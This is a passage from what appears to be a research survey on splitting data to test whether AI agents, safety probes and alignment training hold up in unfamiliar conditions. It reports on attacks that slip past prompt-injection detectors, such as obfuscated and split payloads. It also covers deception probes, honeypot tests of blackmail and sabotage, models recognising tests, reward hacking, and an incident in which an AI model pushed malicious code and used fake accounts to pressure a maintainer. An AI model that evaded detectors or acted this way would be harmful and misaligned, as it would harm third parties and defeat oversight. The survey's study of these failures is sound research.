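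AUROC was computed within each task and then averaged over tasks, so a classifier cannot raise its score by recognising the task. With about 33 labelled runs per task, Precog-RM scored between 0.78 and 0.95 in nine combinations of benchmark and model. With two successes and two failures per task, it did at least as well as the best classifier trained separately for each task on eight successes and eight failures.

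Gill and colleagues computed these scores only on tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The scores also don't measure how well Precog-RM would judge the first run of a new task. That limitation doesn't matter in some kinds of reinforcement learning, because the agent attempts each task many times and the first results can serve as examples. Gill and colleagues used the predictor to stop training runs early on tau2-bench, which cut computation by up to 47.3% with about the same success rate.

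The same study shows the effect of the second set of clusters. When Precog-RM had trained on logs from one model, its AUROC averaged 0.86 on new tasks attempted by that model and 0.79 on new tasks attempted by a different model. A developer who plans to replace the model behind an agent should therefore hold out models as well as tasks.

### Agents that store experience

Some agents improve without any change to the model's weights. After a task, they write down advice or a step-by-step procedure, often called a skill, and they read these notes before later tasks. This memory serves as training data and has to stay frozen during the test, because otherwise each test task becomes training data for the next one. *EMMA* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) both build the memory from training tasks and freeze it before testing.

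Even then, the training and test tasks may be of the same types. Niu and colleagues split BBEH-mini, a reasoning benchmark with 23 equally large categories of question, into 92 training questions and 368 test questions. Balancing such a split by category would put four questions from each category in the training set and 16 in the test set.

In one EMMA example, the agent failed a zebra puzzle, in which clues determine who lives in which house. It then stored a general method for such puzzles, instructions for a specialist agent and a rule about when to use them. It solved later zebra puzzles in training at the first attempt, and solved a held-out one in a single step. Under EMMA's rules, the agent may not store the answer or copy part of the question, so this was not simple memorisation. But the stored method could help only because the test contained another zebra puzzle.

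A test balanced by type can therefore support the claim that a little practice with each type helps on new questions of those types. This may be enough for an office that processes 23 kinds of form. The test can't show how the agent would handle a twenty-fourth kind, no matter how many questions it contains. To measure that, the evaluator would have to treat each type as a block and hold out whole types, perhaps a few at a time in rotation. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* did this on a small scale by holding out two types of household chore.

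Niu and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications. After 90 training tasks, they tested agents on 168 normal tasks and on 417 challenge tasks that require an application absent from training. On average, EMMA completed 84.2% of the normal tasks and 73.8% of the challenge tasks. The next-best method, ACE, which keeps a growing list of advice for a single agent, completed 72.3% and 67.4%. The table shows EMMA's lead over ACE with each underlying model.

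| Underlying model | Lead on normal tasks (points) | Lead on challenge tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +13.1 | +1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +5.4 | +4.1 |
| GLM-5 | +17.3 | +15.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | +11.9 | +16.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +11.9 | −5.0 |

EMMA's average lead fell from 11.9 to 6.4 points, possibly because part of it depends on familiar applications. But the pattern differs so much between models that the average is not very informative. The two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty, and the challenge tasks may not always be harder, since ACE with Claude Opus 5 did better on them than on the normal ones. Testing the same agent with an empty memory on both sets would show how much the stored experience contributes to its results on each.

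Wang and colleagues do include an agent without memory, and they found that stored experience can hurt performance on held-out tasks. With Llama-4-Scout, the agent without memory completed 29.3% of household tasks in ALFWorld, while an agent using ExpeL, which stores lessons from earlier runs, completed only 7.2%. But with Qwen3-Coder-Next, ExpeL raised the rate from 70.4% to 88.0%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a stored rule may depend on conditions that are absent from a later task. The agent's actions under a bad rule also enter the records from which it derives new rules, so the error can return even after someone deletes that rule. Their method keeps the records of past runs but writes new guidance for each task only when needed, then discards it. With Llama-4-Scout, the method completed 54.7% of the ALFWorld tasks.

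A split balanced by type could fail to expose a rule that works only under certain conditions if those conditions hold in every familiar type. For example, an agent might learn that purchases never need confirmation because no shop in its training tasks requires it. Testing the agent on new purchases in the same shops would not reveal the mistake, but testing it in a shop with a confirmation page would.

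## Safety detectors and alignment training: new sources, attacks and situations

Developers need detectors that recognise new attacks and models that behave well in new situations. In both cases, the target population includes attacks or situations that are not in the training data.

A common kind of detector is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. Training sets the weights so that the total is high for, say, harmful requests. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a probe at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of asking another language model to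 judge each request.

Activations also reflect the language, layout and topic of a text. Researchers often take harmful prompts from some datasets and harmless ones from others, so a probe can separate the two by learning what each dataset looks like.

### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include requests for harmful help, jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections, and harmless material such as office emails. The main probe was a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message.

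With ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which tests the probe on each dataset after training it on all the others. The AUROC over all the held-out predictions was 0.912. Across four models, the gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. On the official test sets that came with six of the datasets, the AUROC was 0.997. These test sets did not reveal the problem because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

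After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. The source of a prompt from any of these 11 determines its label. Based on the published dataset sizes, a predictor that scored every prompt by the malicious share of its dataset, without reading the prompt, would have an AUROC of about 0.97. The probe's AUROC of 0.996 is not much better, just as the full biomass model barely beat the one that used only coordinates.

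A probe can also identify the dataset a prompt came from. Fomin's classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into parts that are easier to interpret. Accuracy was 89.1% on the raw activations.

This shows that the information was available, but the harm probe may not have relied on it. When Fomin deleted 14 features whose weights depended heavily on one dataset being in the training data, performance barely changed because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that those features caused the gap.

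Datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts are a better check, because knowing a prompt's source isn't enough to determine its label. On five of these datasets the gap was 12.5 points, apparently in accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the gaps in AUROC. The table shows the six datasets with official test sets. Its two accuracy columns use different prompts from each dataset, so the differences between them are approximate.

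| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

The probe lost 25 points on jayavibhav, even though half the prompts there are harmless. Attacks from one source may share wording or structure, which a probe can learn without learning to recognise attacks in general. The probe lost almost nothing on safeguard, so some of what it learned carries over.

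Holding out a dataset removes a source from training and can also remove a kind of attack. Fomin separated the two effects to some extent by also holding out whole categories. Accuracy on direct requests for harmful help then fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because each of the two datasets in this category had previously been in training when the other was tested. In the other three categories, accuracy fell by only one to four points. As with the elk, most of the decline had already occurred when single datasets were held out.

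Fomin tried seven remedies, and none closed the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight, training the classifier to ignore the source, and removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Their effects on held-out accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Removing the 16 directions caused the 1.75-point loss, whereas removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The information that identifies a source therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. This is plausible, since a dataset of attacks hidden in tool replies differs from the others partly because it consists of such attacks.

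### One threshold for every source

The pooled AUROC in Fomin's study compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. A malicious prompt scored by one classifier can rank below a harmless prompt scored by another, even if each ranks its own test prompts well. Part of the drop may therefore come from classifiers scoring on different scales. Differing scales are still a problem in practice, because whoever runs a detector has to choose a threshold before knowing where the next attack will come from, and the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between Fomin's datasets.

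In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set three published prompt-injection detectors to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset. Biswas then applied the same thresholds to other kinds of prompt, after checking that the sources shared no near-duplicates. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. They gave the missed attacks an average probability of 1% or less of being attacks, so sending borderline cases to a human reviewer would not have caught most of them.

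### Holding out kinds of attack

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) compares a random split with one that keeps whole types of attack out of training. The dataset has 5,441 artificial prompts, many made by combining 12 task templates with 48 short documents. The detector is a small language model that takes the prompt text as input rather than another model's activations.

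With a random split, the detector was 100% accurate, but about 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. For the other split, Akhi withheld from training attacks in other languages, attacks in encoded or reversed text (obfuscation), and attacks that cut an instruction into pieces for the model to reassemble (payload splitting). Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that always answering "malicious" would have scored.

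The second split changes several things at once, because it also uses new documents, new attack wordings and new harmless instructions. The results by category, from a repeat of the experiment, help to separate them:

| Test prompts | Number | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated attacks (type withheld) | 300 | 18.2% |
| Split attacks (type withheld) | 180 | 88.1% |
| Attacks inside or after a document (known types, new wording) | 323 | 100% |
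| Harmless instructions inside a document (new wording) | 161 | 78.5% |

The detector missed only attacks of withheld types, and caught every attack of a known type despite the new wording and documents. Obfuscated attacks account for about four-fifths of all errors. Without these attacks, accuracy would have been about 94% instead of 75.5%, so the result depends heavily on how many of them Akhi put in the test.

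An unseen type of attack may also be harder to detect, which would lower the score even if the detector had trained on it. Akhi's next experiment largely rules out this explanation for the low score. Adding just 24 obfuscated and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining attacks and the harmless prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. Any test with withheld attacks can include this control.

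Adding the 24 examples also made the detector mistake harmless encoded text for attacks. Akhi wrote new harmless prompts using encodings absent from the dataset, and the detector's accuracy on them fell from 92.0% to 9.3% after the addition. All the encoded text in its training data was malicious, so it treated encoding as a sign of attack. Fomin's single-class datasets have the same problem, and a test that withholds only attacks cannot reveal it.

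The same limitation applies to AdvGuard, a more successful detector described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). It detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. When the researchers held out each of four attack families in turn, AdvGuard detected an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false alarms. This is strong evidence that detection transfers between different kinds of attack with the same goal. But the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so a detector could do well by flagging anything that looks different from that pool. Holding out a source of harmless prompts as well would test this.

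A large collection of attacks can also contain very few blocks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the prompts in one published attack set all shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters added to the end. The set was therefore a single block for any claim about new harmful requests. The researchers rebuilt it with 850 different requests.

### A shift the designers expected

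A detector can keep its performance in new conditions if its designers know what will change. Kramár and colleagues used only short prompts to train probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words), with harmful requests placed before, after or within large amounts of code.

A probe that averages its score over all the tokens missed 99.13% of these attacks, because a short request has almost no effect on an average over so much code. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.03%, though it had never trained on long prompts. Another design, trained on long prompts, missed 1.34%, but its training cost 22 times as much.

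The new probe was much weaker elsewhere. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, although its training data included such conversations, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Its design solved the problem of length but gave it no particular advantage against disguised attacks.

### Training data that fit two explanations

Holding out a source does not expose a misleading feature that accompanies the label in every source, like the coin's fixed position in CoinRun.

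Some researchers use probes to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use. In their data, the tests are usually benchmark questions in a fixed format, and the real use is free-form chat. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied purpose and format separately. A probe trained in the usual way labelled 94.5% of real user requests as tests after a language model rewrote them in benchmark format. It labelled none of the conversational test prompts as tests.

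When the training data contained all four combinations of purpose and format, the first error fell to 7.2% and the probe recognised every conversational test prompt. However, training and test data shared their sources, because Devbunova split the four sets of prompts at random. The conversational test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset instead of the purpose of a test.

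*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied the problem in a game where a language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its instructions. The model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give. Suppose a researcher uses only these conversations to train a probe to detect the true bit. A probe for the prescribed answer would have the same training data, so the data don't determine which of the two the probe detects.

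With rivals, the true answer and the prescribed answer are opposites, so a probe whose AUROC as a detector of truth is a must have an AUROC of 1 − a as a detector of the prescribed answer. Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to rivals every time. At the model's final layer, the probe scored 0.006 as a detector of truth on rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same test cases, so the first probe's low score is not evidence that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

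That probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the explanations, only that the truth was still readable from the activations. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to deceive rivals. Two probes were perfect on held-out ally conversations but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. More ally conversations could not have shown which probe to trust, just as more mazes with yellow lines could not show whether an agent followed colour or shape.

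The remedy needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The game is also very simple. Its instructions state the bit, so the probe may just be reading a stored copy of it. When an instructed version of Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe could still read it perfectly, but only from the deeper layers. The model also lied on only some of the rival trials.

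Deception also takes many forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. Using the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, while using the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because the researchers matched probes to kinds of deception after seeing the results.

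### Training a model to behave well

Developers who train a model on examples of good behaviour face the same problem. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes these developers' central assumption, that good behaviour learned in training will carry over to relevant real situations. It cites a case in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

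Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this assumption at Anthropic on older Claude models. Their main test used three honeypots, fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal through misconduct (blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime). The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average misconduct rate after different kinds of extra training.

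| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI does not take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

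Training on the similar scenarios worked well on the honeypots once the responses included reasons, but it did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of behaviour. Training on the advice conversations worked as well on the honeypots with one twenty-eighth of the data, and it gave the best overall result in the audit. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks, whereas in the honeypots the AI has to act.

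Training on even less similar material also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

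These results are evidence both for and against transfer. Some training carried over to situations that looked very different, but a low score on the honeypots did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In the last step of producing the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the conversations' dissimilarity does not explain why they worked.

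There are also only three honeypot scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues used them to compare many versions of the training data. The version that did best may lead partly by chance, so the audit is a cleaner test of it. But the audit covers many kinds of misconduct. If training against blackmail and sabotage doesn't improve the audit result, the reason might be that the audit tests for other faults, not that the training works only in familiar scenarios.

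*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by choosing held-out tests for the same underlying fault as the training tests, though the scenario, domain or format may differ. For example, the held-out test for power seeking uses text games set aside from a benchmark, while the one for prompt injection switches to tasks in which the model acts as an agent. A poor result is then more likely to come from the unfamiliar situation than from an unrelated fault.

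Researchers could also measure how unfamiliar a situation is to the model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies models that misbehave widely after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Before that training, the researchers measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. Misbehaviour tended to spread less to prompts that were farther from this average. If good behaviour follows the same pattern, this could provide the measure of distance between tasks that agent evaluators lack. It could also show whether the model represents advice conversations and honeypots similarly, even though they look very different to a human reader.

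Models trained in different ways can all get a perfect score on the same test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never used blackmail in the original test, while Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, and the later models had not. In situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a search for failures in a broad range of new simulated workplaces, where agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

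## When a held-out block is not new to the model

A blocked split separates only the data that the analyst divides. The training data of the language model behind an agent may include the held-out tasks, or the model's developers may have tuned it on them. The same program or author may also have produced every block, and the tests may contain cues that are absent in real use.

### Published tasks and their solutions

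SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from the public history of popular Python projects. Web text collected for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, probably includes the bug reports and fixes behind these tasks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what models remember of them. They showed a model the task's identifier and a few fragments of the bug report, without the code, then added more fragments each round. Human experts looked in the model's responses for correct details that the prompt had not contained. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and recalled details of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

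A model can often infer which file to fix from hints in the fault report, without recalling it from training. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a comparison by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on code outside the benchmark. The 53% figure is a rough indication of how often models can find the file by inference alone.

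To test whether familiarity raises scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the code. They replaced the project's own names (Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite") and translated the agent's commands back to the original names before running them. They also reworded the bug reports, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

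| Model | Original | New names only | Full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7 | not tested | 42.3 |

The new names caused most of the drop, while rewording the fault report lowered scores by at most two points. The agents also had to search more. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same repair.

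The disguise might just make the tasks harder. As a control, Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 17.27% of them, or 19 tasks, with or without the disguise. But on SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional drop in the control would be only four or five tasks, and random variation could easily hide a drop that small.

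Other researchers look for copied text. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks agents to build whole programs from a specification and measures the share of 12-token sequences in the result that also occur in the public original. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the share exceeded half on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks, but for eight other models it never reached half. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that successful solutions to its refactoring and test-writing tasks resembled the originals far less than copies would. Low resemblance doesn't rule out familiarity, because a model can remember which file to open without remembering the repair.

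OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its post *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated. According to The Decoder, the company found that Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and its own GPT-5.2 had memorised some of the published fixes. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later reported that the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise alone can't show how much of the gain comes from familiarity with the tasks, because newer models are more capable and have also trained on later data.

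*Cross-Context Verification* proposes repeating a task in separate sessions, a less demanding check than disguising the code. Nearly identical solutions suggest that the model memorised the answer, since solutions it reasoned out should vary. However, a bug with only one sensible fix will also produce the same answer every time.

### Tasks newer than the model

Evaluators can also use tasks that did not exist when the model's training data ended. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) collected 534 Linux kernel faults reported between April 2024 and December 2025. Agents' patches had the same structure and logic as the developer's up to 25% more often for faults fixed before the model's cutoff date. *SWE-rebench* (2025) compared tasks from January 2025 with tasks from March and April, and only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later ones.

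A drop after the cutoff can also mean that newer tasks are harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) corrects for this with control models whose training data extend past the newest task, so that the target's cutoff date has no special meaning for them:

leakage = (target's score before − after) − (controls' score before − after)

Suppose the target model's score falls from 60% to 45% at its cutoff and the controls' score falls from 62% to 54% at the same date. The estimated leakage is 15 − 8 = 7 points, provided the newer tasks are harder by the same amount for all models.

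This method works best if leakage stops abruptly at the cutoff. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the estimate on programming-contest problems was 5.1 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The clearest gaps appeared in April and May 2024, before the model's July cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* therefore does not claim to have detected leakage, and suggests that contest solutions from that spring had spread unevenly through the training data.

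The absence of a drop doesn't prove that a test is clean either. *Test of Time* (2025) took contest problems on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop after their cutoffs and had another model rewrite them without changing the solutions. On the rewritten problems, the drop disappeared. The new wording may have stopped triggering recall, or it may have changed how hard the problems were. Either way, someone who sees only the rewritten test can't conclude that the models had never trained on the originals.

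Date-based tests are also running short of tasks. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the stated cutoffs of some leading models reach June 2026, which leaves only months of newer material. Later stages of training may use newer data than pretraining. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, has pretraining data up to September 2025 and later training data up to May 2026. The sources that *Beyond Passing Tests* examined give no cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Without the training data, an evaluator can't calculate an area of applicability either. If the training data is open, as it is for Olmo 3, evaluators can search it directly for the test tasks.

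### Tuning on unseen rooms

Developers usually try many versions of an agent and keep the one that does best in held-out environments. The agent never trains in those environments, but the choice between versions still uses information about them. Suppose all the versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two points. The highest-scoring of ten versions will score on average about 3 points above its true level, and the highest-scoring of a hundred about 5 points.

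*On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a possible case of this problem. In the ALFRED benchmark, an agent follows written instructions, such as "Put a chilled pan on the counter", in simulated rooms. One set of rooms is kept out of training and used for validation, which means comparing versions of the agent during development. The final test uses another set of rooms that appears in neither training nor validation. Kim and colleagues chose their model's design and training length by its performance on the validation tasks, then submitted the best version, called VAM, to the benchmark's server. The table compares VAM's success rates (in %) with those of two earlier agents.

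| Agent | Unseen rooms, validation | Unseen rooms, test | Familiar rooms, validation | Familiar rooms, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWIT | 9.70 | 8.37 | 33.70 | 29.16 |
| ABP | 12.55 | 15.43 | 42.93 | 44.55 |
| VAM | 13.8 | 8.57 | 40.9 | 35.42 |

VAM's success rate was 1.25 points higher than ABP's in the unseen validation rooms but almost 7 points lower in the unseen test rooms. The validation lead was smaller than the variation between random seeds, which was about 3 points. Kim and colleagues suspect that their design choices particularly suited the look of the validation rooms. This can't fully explain the reversal, because VAM also lost more than 5 points between validation and test in rooms it had trained in, while ABP gained.

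Kim and colleagues suggest ranking methods by their average result over several training runs instead of a single run. This reduces the error from seeds, but not the error from having few validation rooms. A further set of rooms that developers use only once would help with both. ALFRED's server accepts one submission a week per account, which slows tuning on the test set but still allows 52 attempts a year. Kim and colleagues also suspect that researchers with a poor test result usually keep changing the model until the result improves, and publish only then.

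### One generator behind every block

All of ALFRED's rooms come from the same simulator, AI2-THOR, and VAM's image-recognition component had already been trained on images from it. An unseen room therefore still has familiar physics and kinds of object. The coin in CoinRun showed the same weakness. Any feature that a generator gives to every block affects all the scores together, so neither a blocked split nor clustered error bars can reveal its effect.

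In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would attack third parties uninvolved in the exercise during 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The scenarios were diverse, but one automated pipeline wrote them all and Claude Opus 5 steered every simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models in less than 10%. The 100 scenarios may therefore provide little more evidence than one would about how GPT-6 Astra behaves on real systems.

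A more realistic simulator reduces the problem. When Williams and colleagues simulated coding work at OpenAI, they gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then had to identify the real run in pairs of one real and one simulated. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, and another model might detect flaws that both miss. Evaluators can also build scenarios with several unrelated pipelines and compare the results.

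Shared infrastructure can link runs during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other, so their runs were not independent.

### Signs that a test is a test

Tests tend to share features that real use lacks, whoever wrote them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether a recorded run came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the runs from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists recalling the benchmark itself as another way models can recognise a test. Pretraining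 on public tasks can therefore distort a safety test even if it doesn't help the model solve anything.

The distortion can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Both possibilities arose after an incident in July 2026. During an AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less in follow-up tests but more often said they were being tested. In 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that its alignment might be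 under test, and the newer models did so much more often. AISI therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment.

Models that recognise a test do not always behave differently, though. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Mythos 5 had wrongly described the maintainer as simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, it still attacked in every run, although it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. Its belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains little of what it did. Opus 5.5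 seems to differ, since suspecting an alignment test generally led it not to attack.

Reusing real conversations removes many of the signs that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had a model continue real ChatGPT conversations, all three measures of test recognition stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. The method can easily miss rare, dangerous failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, so evaluators still have to write scenarios for these. Researchers have also adjusted a model's activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users, but this requires access to the model's internals.

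### When users bring familiar tasks

A model's familiarity with a codebase is a legitimate advantage if the model will also have it in use. Rabinowicz and Rosset proved that a test is unbiased when its cases relate to the training data in the same way that future cases will. The maintainers of Django want an agent that already knows Django, and a test with disguised names would underestimate how well it works for them. They gain nothing from an agent that remembers old fixes, because next month's bugs have no published fix. A test on new bugs in the original code suits them best, while a company with private code would learn more from a test on disguised or private projects.

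Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, apply similar reasoning to models that recognise tests. If a task itself makes a model suspicious and real users will bring the same task, the model will be suspicious in use too, so the test still represents that use. This reasoning doesn't apply to signs found only in tests, such as the fabricated tool results that GPT-6 Astra detected.

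## How to split data for tests of alignment in unfamiliar conditions

The three positions on splitting data are compatible. An evaluator can draw test environments at random, keep related episodes on the same side of the split, and choose test data that differ from the training data about as much as real use will. The following procedure, which combines these ideas, is a proposal rather than established practice, although existing benchmarks and software already implement several of its steps.

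1. State the claim and the target population.
2. List everything that episodes share.
3. Measure how much each shared feature matters.
4. Choose blocks, and add buffers where blocks have no clear edge.
5. Check that the training data still cover the other conditions.
6. Plot the score against distance from the training data.
7. Lock away a final test set before tuning anything.
8. Calculate intervals over blocks.
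9. State where the result applies.

The list adapts a workflow by Roberts and colleagues, who first measure the dependence in the raw data and then ask what the model will have to predict. This version starts with the claim because the claim determines which kinds of dependence matter.

Suppose a company wants to detect reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests its program has to pass. The company has 12 simulated environments in four families (coding, data analysis, office work and games), with three environments in each. Each environment has ten templates, each template generates five tasks from different random seeds, and an agent attempts each task four times. That makes 2,400 episodes, and experts label each one as hacking or honest.

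### A split for each claim

The claim that "the detector works in unfamiliar conditions" is too vague to test. The table shows four claims that are more precise and the four-fold cross-validation split each one needs.

| Split | Held out in each fold | What test and training episodes share | Claim that the score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| By run | One of the four runs of every task | Task, template, environment | The detector works on new runs of these 600 tasks |
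| By template | 30 of the 120 templates | Environment | It works on new templates in these 12 environments |
| By environment | Three environments from different families | Family | It works in new environments of these four kinds |
| By environment family | One whole family | Only what all families have in common | It works in new kinds of environment |

Under every split, the detector trains on 1,800 episodes, and each of the 2,400 episodes is tested exactly once, so a lower score further down the table can't come from a smaller training set or harder test episodes. Splitting by seed would add a row for new tasks from known templates.

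*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) has a similar table for agent benchmarks, in which a benchmark for agents that should handle any task in one domain needs held-out tasks, and a benchmark for general-purpose agents needs held-out domains. Only one of the eight single-domain benchmarks and neither of the two general-purpose ones met this standard, even though an announced plan to add such a test set was enough to count. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) also separates new tasks, new environments and new domains, and notes that studies of household agents define generalization in substantially different ways. A claim about generalization should therefore state whether it refers to new tasks, environments or domains.

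### What the episodes share

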